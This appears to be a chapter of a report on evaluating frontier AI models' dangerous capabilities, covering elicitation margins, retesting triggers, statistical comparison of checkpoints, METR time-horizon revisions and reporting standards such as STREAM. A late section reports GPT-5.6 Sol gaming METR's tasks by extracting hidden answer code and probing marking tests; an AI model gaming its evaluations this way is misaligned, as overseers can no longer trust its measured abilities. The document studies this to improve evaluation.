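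Testing more often can also lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that its safety policy required evaluations every three months in its first year. The company finished one round three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation, and some of its evaluations still lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

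### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, UK AISI tested an Anthropic model before and after the developer improved it. The main test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network described earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI received later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

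Doubling the success rate sounds like a large improvement, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to be sure. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the checkpoint made no difference. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If those nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the probability that exactly k of them belonged to the earlier checkpoint would be

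```
P(k) = C(9, k) × C(11, 10 − k) / C(20, 10)

P(3 or fewer) = 34,166 / 184,756 = 0.185
two-sided p   = 2 × 0.185 = 0.37
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The probability doubles because an equally large difference in the other direction would have been just as surprising. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of this size more than a third of the time, and the counts do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint for a good chance of detecting the difference.

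The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports 0 of 10 for all other models. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for Cooling Tower alone. An exact test that combines the two attacks gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

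Epoch also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, and the early version of Mythos Preview was close to it. The index includes AISI's simulated attacks, so it isn't fully independent evidence, but its breadth makes a real improvement likely.

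The two versions caused a public misunderstanding. Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI points out that they weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the published results came from the early version. AISI's first report also described a weaker checkpoint than the one Anthropic's partners were already using.

A test can detect such an improvement only if the earlier score leaves room for a higher one. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's main hacking set on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so a later checkpoint could not score higher on them. AISI is building harder tests, including some with active defenders.

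### A worked example of a safety margin

Suppose a model scores 10% on a test of a dangerous ability, and its developer has decided that a score of 50% would require stronger safeguards. Whether the 40-point gap is large enough depends on how much the score could rise before the next test.

METR's experiment with GPT-4 provides two possible estimates. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, and METR's own later improvements to the harness raised it from 30% to 38%. An evaluator can add these gains in percentage points, but a gain of 25 points can't apply everywhere, because a model that already scores 90% has only ten points left. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and adding the same amount to the log-odds means multiplying the odds by the same factor:

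```
factor for 5% → 30%:   (0.30/0.70) / (0.05/0.95) = 8.14
new odds from 10%:     (0.10/0.90) × 8.14 = 0.905
new score:             0.905 / (1 + 0.905) = 47.5%
```

An evaluator could also assume that the success rate itself grows by the same factor, in this case six. The forecasts differ widely.

| Forecast for a model that now scores 10% | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Same multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
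| Gain from post-training (5% → 30%) | 35% | 47.5% | 60% |
| Gain from later harness work (30% → 38%) | 18% | 13.7% | 12.7% |

The forecast depends most on which checkpoint was tested. If it was a base model, the forecast is at least 35% and may cross the threshold. If the developer had already trained the model to follow instructions and act as an agent, the forecast stays below 20% on every scale. An evaluator who uses the second row's forecast for a base model would leave far too little margin.

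The choice of scale also matters, especially for the base model, where it determines whether the forecast falls above or below the threshold. Two measured gains aren't enough to establish which scale is right. Evaluators would need before-and-after scores for many models with different starting scores to see on which scale the gain stays most nearly constant.

Reversing the same calculation gives a warning level, which is the highest current score that would keep the forecast below 50%. For a base model, the warning level is 25% if the gain is measured in points but only about 11% if it is measured in log-odds. For a post-trained model, it is 42% in points and 41% in log-odds. The choice of scale hardly matters for the post-trained model because the gain is small and the warning level is close to the 50% threshold.

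These forecasts use METR's central estimates, which are uncertain. METR's scores were 5% ± 2 for the base model and 30% ± 6 for the post-trained model. If both scores are off by their full margins in opposite directions, the log-odds forecast could be as low as 32% or as high as 67%. The true gain from METR's later improvements could be as large as about 16 points, so a cautious evaluator would plan for 26% instead of 18%. These figures are an example of how to calculate a margin and are not suitable as a standard allowance.

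### Margins measured in compute or months

Anthropic used to express its margin as an amount of training. Its first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. For example, tripling computing power and making algorithms three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold. The policy required new tests after every fourfold increase, or after three months of accumulated improvements in post-training. Since effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, the sixfold buffer left a factor of only 1.5 for anything the testers had missed.

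Later enhancements to a model could easily exceed Anthropic's sixfold buffer. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a single one that the testers hadn't tried could use up most of the buffer. Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's scores.

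Evaluators can also set a margin by time, using the trend in what new models can do. If models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete, doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every 8 months, which implies growth by a factor of 1.7 in six months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises that factor to 2.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A six-month margin set in November would soon have been too small.

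This trend compares successive models, so it doesn't measure how much one model improves after its release. It is more useful for deciding how soon to test the next model in training.

### Forecasts of later gains

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel attempted a general forecast for SaferAI, which works on risk assessment. They extended the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected into a trend over time, because users of a stolen or openly released model will keep adding new tools and training methods to it. An evaluator would prefer a forecast made for the specific model being tested.

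They call their estimates very rough and conclude that current data is insufficient. They had to guess many of the inputs, and their forecast is for an ill-defined "average task", while a safety decision needs a forecast for a particular dangerous task. They want experiments that measure dangerous abilities directly and show how well different enhancements combine.

How enhancements combine can matter more than the size of any one of them. If ten enhancements were each worth a fivefold increase in compute and their effects multiplied, together they would be worth almost a ten-millionfold increase. If they all fixed the same weakness, they would be worth little more than fivefold. Adding separate gains together can give badly wrong predictions. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, adding the separate gains from more reasoning effort and a better harness to the starting score would predict 143%.

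Opinions differ on whether the margins need to grow as models improve. In a comment on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, one reader guesses that the elicitation gap has shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of what a model can easily do. That guess fits METR's small later gain for GPT-4 and Wallace and colleagues' finding that further fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. But it covers only models run with the amount of computing they used in training. With more computing, the gap may be growing, since UK AISI finds that recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens.

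The same reader suggests a way to set a margin for tasks with no clear right answer, such as planning a long project. Developers can't easily train models on these tasks, so ordinary tests may understate what a model could do. The evaluator measures the model on tasks it was trained for and assumes that, with better elicitation, the model could do as well on tasks with no clear answer. This assumption is cautious, but it requires some way to judge whether two very different tasks are equally hard.

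### Retesting models on the developer's servers

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can test again whenever methods improve, and withdraw the model or add safeguards if a result is bad. On this view, the first test does not have to anticipate every future technique. Redwood Research describes this as dividing a changing situation into short periods in which the model and its surroundings stay roughly fixed. At the start of each period, the developer tests the model with a red team, a group that stands in for people who might misuse it.

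The red team does not have to outdo the whole research community. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. Both groups can read the same published research, so when someone publishes a better fine-tuning method, the red team can use it in the next round.

This argument depends on the weights staying secure. If someone steals them, the developer can keep testing the model but can no longer limit how people use it. Keeping the weights secure takes continual work. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That many issues suggests a developer shouldn't assume its weights will stay secure, although the count doesn't show that anyone could have taken them.

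The approach also needs short intervals between tests. If tests are six months apart and a better harness can appear at any time, users will have it for three months on average before the next test, and for almost six at worst. Some harm done in that time can't be reversed. For example, a developer that stops serving a model can't take back working malware the model has already written.

Retesting shortens the period that a margin has to cover but doesn't remove the need for one. A developer can shorten that period further by running a quick test whenever an important new method appears, instead of waiting for the next scheduled test.

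A model with a public fine-tuning service falls between a hosted model and a released one. Outsiders can train the model on their own examples, so the red team has to as well, but the developer can still close the service. UK AISI lists opening such a service among the changes that call for a new test.

### When anyone can download the weights

A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, even if a later test shows that the release was a mistake. The evaluation before release therefore has to allow for what people will do with the model afterwards, which is why Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it.

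No evaluation can fully establish a model's worst case. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't assemble a team to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. Testers can also use only the methods that exist at the time, so a worst-case test shows only what a model can do with those methods. Testers have to add a margin for later methods, and the forecasts available for setting that margin are weak.

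An evaluation that must account for later methods needs a stated budget, as elicitation does, and a stated period. For example, an evaluator might ask what a group with $1 million could achieve within three years. The period can reasonably end when the same people can get an equally capable model another way, because the older release then adds little to the danger.

OpenAI similarly compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. This comparison is fair for a single release but can mislead over a series. If ten developers in turn release a model that scores three points higher than the last, each can say that its release made little difference, although together they have raised the best available model's score by 30 points. Evaluators can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed threshold.

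The evidence supports retesting as the main protection for a hosted model, provided that its weights are secure and the tests are prompt. For released weights, a worst-case test is clearly better than testing only the released version, but how much further margin to add is mostly guesswork. Further training of gpt-oss produced small gains, which suggests that the margin could be modest where the developer has already trained the model heavily on similar tasks. The effect of larger token budgets on hacking tasks suggests that the margin should be much bigger if the first test used little compute.

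Testing a model after its release still has some value. Defenders can use the results to decide which weaknesses to fix. Before releasing its next model, the developer can use them to check whether its margin was large enough.

### What triggers a new evaluation

Anthropic's rules now rely on judgement instead of fixed intervals. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports cover all publicly deployed models and some that only staff use, but they don't have to accompany each new release.

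Between these reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new public model if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings, and automated AI research. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of the last two kinds.

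Anthropic must compare each new model with the last one it analysed, so the gains from several small unanalysed updates would add up. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is significantly more capable, and the policy sets no limit on how much further training can happen before that test. The old rule of a fourfold increase in compute was crude, but an outsider who knew the amount of compute could check whether the company had followed it.

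Under the policy, a new input type does not by itself require a separate analysis. If Anthropic gave a model the ability to hear, it would have to produce one only if it judged the new model significantly more capable or, for a model used internally, significantly riskier. A model that gained hearing but lost some skill in mathematics might not qualify, even if it could help with tasks that earlier models couldn't attempt. The next scheduled report would still cover the model if it was publicly deployed.

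Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability. Axios reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the document after finding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate framework describing how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

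California's act, passed in 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Whether adding image input counts as a substantial modification is open to dispute. The European Code, also from 2025, asks companies that sign it to update a model's safety report when its capabilities change materially, for instance through further post-training or new tools. The European Commission's guidelines separately give a rough criterion for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. Many added modalities would probably need far less than that, so the criterion is little help in deciding whether a new test is needed.

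UK AISI's broader list of changes that might justify testing again includes web search and other new tools, fine-tuning for a specific field, longer context windows, and outside advances such as new agent frameworks or ways around safeguards. New input types are not among the examples, but UK AISI also mentions significant feature releases, which would reasonably cover them.

Retesting a model whenever it gains a new input type would be useful, because the new input type can allow tasks that the earlier tests left out. It would not be enough on its own, though, because the image scores of Mistral's model rose after text-only training, which would not have triggered a retest.

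## How to report a result that may be revised

To decide whether a retest score contradicts the old one, readers need to know what the first evaluator tested, how hard they tried, and what they concluded from the result. The conclusion needs the most care, because a success and a failure support different claims.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

If a model completes a simulated attack on a network, that checkpoint can carry out the attack with that harness and budget. Only a flaw in the original test, such as a bug in the scoring program, would overturn this finding, so a later failure does not. A failure shows only that the stated effort did not elicit the ability. Someone with a better harness may succeed a week later, and the report of the failure will still be correct.

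Bad luck can also cause a failure. If the attempts are independent, setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with them:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = 10:    26%
n = 100:    3%
```

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task might still have a success rate of one in four. That estimate allows only for chance with the same set-up, and a better prompt or a larger budget could raise the rate further.

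| Result | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 attempts | "Checkpoint X can complete this attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, with harness H and 100 million tokens per attempt." | "X completes this attack 30% of the time." |
| 0 successes in 10 attempts | "We did not get X to complete this attack in 10 attempts with harness H and 100 million tokens each. We did not try fine-tuning." | "X cannot carry out this attack." |

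The 30% claim goes too far because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

A safety decision often needs a stronger claim than "we did not succeed". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, describes when a low score can support such a claim. Its example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. Choosing an answer is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has that skill.

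That reasoning assumes that the test is easier than the dangerous task and that the score reflects the model's ability. The second assumption fails if the model refuses to answer, as gpt-oss did on OpenAI's long biology questions, or answers in a form that the marking program can't read. Even a well-supported negative claim should therefore state how much effort went into the test, for example: "This score is strong evidence that people who can put in no more effort than we did could not get this ability from the model."

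### What a later reader needs to know

Evaluators can make most later comparisons possible by recording nine things.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version, and whether customers receive the same one |
| Training stage | Base model, fine-tuned or after reinforcement learning; with or without refusal training |
| Active modalities | The input types the model accepts, and those the test used |
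| Elicitation effort and budget | Staff time, methods tried, any fine-tuning, number of attempts, tokens or dollars |
| Harness | Name, version and tools; what it keeps from earlier steps; when it stops a run |
| Task version | Edition and number of questions, including any left out or rewritten |
| Scoring rule | Answer format; treatment of refusals, missing answers and cheating; method of analysis |
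| Date | When the test took place, and when each correction followed |
| Lapse conditions | Changes after which nobody should rely on the result |

A small difference in answer format can hide an improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test in which OpenAI asked o1 and o3 for one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59%. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked the same models to pick out every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

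A success stays true of the tested checkpoint indefinitely, but a failure becomes less informative whenever computing gets cheaper or someone publishes a better method, even if the weights never change. New weights make both kinds of result out of date as descriptions of the product, and some laws already treat certain changes as a reason for new documentation.

The entry below is invented. Neither the model nor the test exists.

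| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Heron 2, saved 14 September 2026. Customers receive a version that also has refusal training. |
| Training stage | After reinforcement learning, without refusal training |
| Active modalities | Accepts text and images; all questions given as text |
| Elicitation | Two engineers for three weeks, using 50 separate practice questions. No fine-tuning. One attempt per question, at most 2 million tokens. |
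| Harness | ReAct loop 1.3 with web search and Python; keeps all earlier reasoning |
| Test | ProtocolFix 2.1: find the error in each of 200 laboratory procedures |
| Scoring | A program compares answers with a key. Missing answers (3) and answers obtained by cheating (none found) count as wrong. |
| Result | 122 right, or 61% (95% interval 54% to 68%), tested 21 September 2026 |
| Claim | With this effort, Heron 2 can reach at least about 54% on questions like these. We did not establish an upper limit. |
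| Lapses | When the weights change, when a published method raises a similar model's score by 10 points, or on 31 March 2027 |
| Corrections | 2 October 2026: we corrected one faulty answer key. The earlier result was 121 right. |

The claim uses 54% instead of 61% because luck may have raised the score. The modality line also shows that the model accepts images but nobody gave it a photograph of a failed experiment.

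### How STREAM compares with published reports

STREAM has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each criterion, a reviewer gives a developer's model report one point, half a point or none. The criteria cover most of the items above, including the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the scoring and the statistical uncertainty. If the developer tested an earlier version than the one it released, the report can get full credit only if it estimates how much the two differ in capability.

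STREAM also requires the developer to predict how better elicitation and tools might change the model's performance in the next three to six months and, if it releases the weights, in the next 12 to 24 months. The developer must also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and it gets full credit only if it discloses whether it registered in advance how it would interpret the evidence.

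None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers later corrections, the input types the model accepts, or the changes that would make a result no longer valid. STREAM counts only information in the model report. A developer that publishes a correction in a separate blog post should therefore add it to the report too, or people who find only the report will keep citing the old number.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The report on OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reports were probably worse.

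Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison went unmet in all three reports. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Without the elicitation details, readers can't tell whether a higher score a year later reflects new training or more effort at elicitation. Each of the other 16 criteria was at least partly met in at least one report, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others.

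Those grades describe practice in 2025, and companies may have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a change log before its introduction, which goes beyond what STREAM requires. OpenAI also writes that it is "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology, chemistry and hacking. That wording describes a decision about safeguards, so a reader who wants to compare models still needs the scores behind it.

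McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, provided that outsiders have enough information to notice the flaws. NAAIMES likewise leaves the interpretation of results out of its guidance for testers.

Government and research groups are still working out common formats. The US standards institute NIST sought comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for recording results. It also reports systematic gaps in what evaluators disclose, based on 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks.

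### Reporting a change on the same questions

Suppose an earlier checkpoint of the invented model Heron 2 got 110 of the same 200 questions right (55%), and the newer one got 122 right (61%). These totals don't show how many individual answers changed.

| | Newer checkpoint right | Newer checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint right | 92 | 18 |
| Earlier checkpoint wrong | 30 | 60 |

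Thirty questions became right and 18 became wrong. With b for the gains, c for the losses and n for the number of questions, the calculation is

```
gain            = (b − c) / n  =  (30 − 18) / 200  =  6.0 points
standard error  = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n
                = √(48 − 0.72) / 200  =  3.4 points
95% interval    = 6.0 ± 1.96 × 3.4  =  6.0 ± 6.7 points
```

The interval runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the newer checkpoint may be no better overall, although 48 answers changed, or it may be 12 points better. An evaluator who wrote "no significant change" would hide the possibility of the larger gain, which is the one that matters for safety. The evaluator could report the result more fully by writing, "On the same 200 questions, the newer checkpoint gained 30 and lost 18, a net gain of 6 points (95% interval −0.7 to 12.7)."

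If the evaluator treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the uncertainty would be ±9.7 points. Pairing the two answers to each question reduces the uncertainty by an amount that depends on how the answers changed. If 12 answers had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, the scores would still be 55% and 61%, but the uncertainty would be ±3.3 points and the gain would be clear.

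For this reason, checking whether two scores' intervals overlap can mislead. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that if two models score 83 and 87 out of 100 and their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. That is sensible advice for someone who has only the totals, but evaluators who have both sets of answers should compare them question by question.

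METR found such a case when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a program from UK AISI. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes in Inspect (interval 39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but when METR (2026) compared the scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference. On METR's newer tasks, o3's horizons were almost equal, at 116 and 119 minutes, so the advantage may have depended on the tasks.

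Some of the 48 changes in the Heron example could be noise. Running the earlier checkpoint twice would show how many answers change without any new training. If the questions come in groups, such as five about the same experiment, answers within a group tend to change together, so the interval above is too narrow. METR accounts for this by resampling whole families of tasks.

Evaluators should also list the gains and losses by subject because, as with GPT-4's exams, they can cancel out in the total.

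### When the test changes and the model doesn't

METR's time horizons have changed several times without any change to the models. METR fits a curve to each model's results, with t for the time a task takes a skilled person:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
```

The number β sets how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR can get a different h if it changes the tasks, its estimates of how long people take to do them, the scoring, or its curve-fitting method.

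In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could cheat on them. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, although the model itself had not changed. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

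The new tasks did not affect all models equally.

| 50% time horizon in minutes | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is about 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 59 times as long on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's new value with GPT-4's old one would give a factor of 25, which is not the ratio on either set of tasks. An evaluator who changes a test therefore needs to run older models on the new version too.

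METR reran 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, some needed large changes to the harness, and some had been too weak when they came out to affect the trend. METR ran two models shortly before their developer withdrew them. Evaluators who expect to revise a test should rerun important models while they still can, or arrange lasting access to the weights.

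For models released since 2023, the doubling time also changed, from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. Strong models succeed on most of METR's tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake made these models' horizons too long. METR (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR didn't need to do new runs, because the models, harnesses and tasks had stayed the same.

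Even without mistakes, the curve can give odd results. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures had flattened the curve and moved its 50% point toward longer tasks.

Leaving out public tasks also shortened Opus 4.6's horizon, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects the model is just good at the few research-engineering tasks that caused most of the difference. The model could instead have seen the answers in training, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no memorised information from the research-engineering tasks in simple checks.

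METR was right to replace the old values because the penalty was a mistake. But using only private tasks, or a different curve, would be a reasonable alternative to METR's method, and in such cases an evaluator should publish the range of results rather than switch methods. METR finds that most reasonable alternatives stay within its published intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. METR (2026) warns that many people overstate the precision of its time horizons.

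### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat cheating can matter far more than any of these revisions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to learn what the marking tests contained.

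| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. None shows how often the model would have succeeded if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a value if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting them as successes confuses the ability to do the work with the ability to get around the test.

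The 11.3-hour figure is the best one to compare with METR's earlier values because METR scored those by the same rule. The comparison is still imperfect, since a model that cheats more has more attempts marked as failures. Fixing the bugs and rerunning those tasks would help. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a new prompt might change the score without changing the model's ability.

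Evaluators should also report the cheating separately. A model that can find hidden source code has shown a skill that matters for hacking, even if it failed the intended task.

### Keeping old results visible

METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the results from the old and new tasks side by side and has a dated list of updates going back to March 2025, so readers who find an old value quoted elsewhere can work out where it came from. In May 2026, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

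The entry for 3 March 2026 mentions a corrected mistake but gives neither the direction nor the size of the change. A better entry would be: "Removed a penalty from the curve fit. We did not rerun any models. Recent 50% horizons fall by up to 20%." Readers would then know that the model and the tasks were unchanged.

ARC Prize left its December 2024 scores for o3-preview in place and added a dated notice when OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different version. It handled costs less well. It recalculated them twice using the prices of other OpenAI models and explained this in dated notes, but the table shows only the latest figures, so someone who had quoted the original cost could not check it there. The research group EvalEval keeps versions of corrections in its public database of results and lets anyone report a wrong number with a source.

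### Would full disclosure help misuse?

Detailed reports could help criminals by revealing dangerous test questions or effective ways around safeguards. But they would find almost nothing to use in most of the checklist, including the checkpoint, the date, the number of questions and the treatment of missing answers.

Elicitation methods are harder to report safely. If a certain kind of fine-tuning doubles a model's score on a weapons test, publishing the method would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. An evaluator can instead publish the effort and the gain, for example that two engineers raised the score from 30% to 60% in three weeks for less than $5,000. Even this could encourage someone to try, so evaluators may have to keep the most serious findings private for a time.

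McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. The AAIMES Network suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. It also recommends keeping many test questions private, because developers might otherwise train on them. Keeping questions private also makes later comparisons more reliable.

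A third party's statement is most useful if that party is free to disagree in public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Evaluators should disclose such terms along with the result.

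### Can thresholds work if the numbers keep changing?

METR's revisions show that changing the tasks can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a company had decided to add safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 5 hours (300 minutes). Claude Opus 4.5 would have been just below that threshold on the old tasks, at 289 minutes, and above it on the new ones, at 320. If the threshold had instead been twice GPT-5's horizon, Opus 4.5 would have crossed it on the old tasks (289 minutes against 276) but not on the new ones (320 against 428).

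No single conversion factor can fix this, because the new tasks changed each model's horizon by a different percentage. The company would have to run models near the threshold on both versions and decide again where to set it.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old tasks and from 170 to 729 on the new ones. Both intervals include 5 hours (300 minutes), so neither set of tasks settled whether the model had passed that threshold. If the company had agreed to add safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval passed 5 hours, it would have added them in either case. Such a rule causes more false alarms, especially when a test has few hard tasks, but small revisions are less likely to reverse its results.

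Revision can also make a threshold easier to use. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR reduced the ratio mainly by increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Leaving the test unchanged would have kept the numbers stable but less informative. The benefit may not last, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already describes the new set as nearly saturated.

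A company can limit the disruption by specifying the test version in its threshold, correcting mistakes immediately, and saving other changes for scheduled updates. When it moves to a new version, it can report whether each model it still offers crosses the threshold under the old and new versions. If the two results differ, the cautious choice is to keep the safeguards until further tests settle the question.

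A threshold decision also doesn't have to depend on one number. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol but still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities, that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, particularly because OpenAI supplied the scores, but it did not depend on how METR counted cheating.
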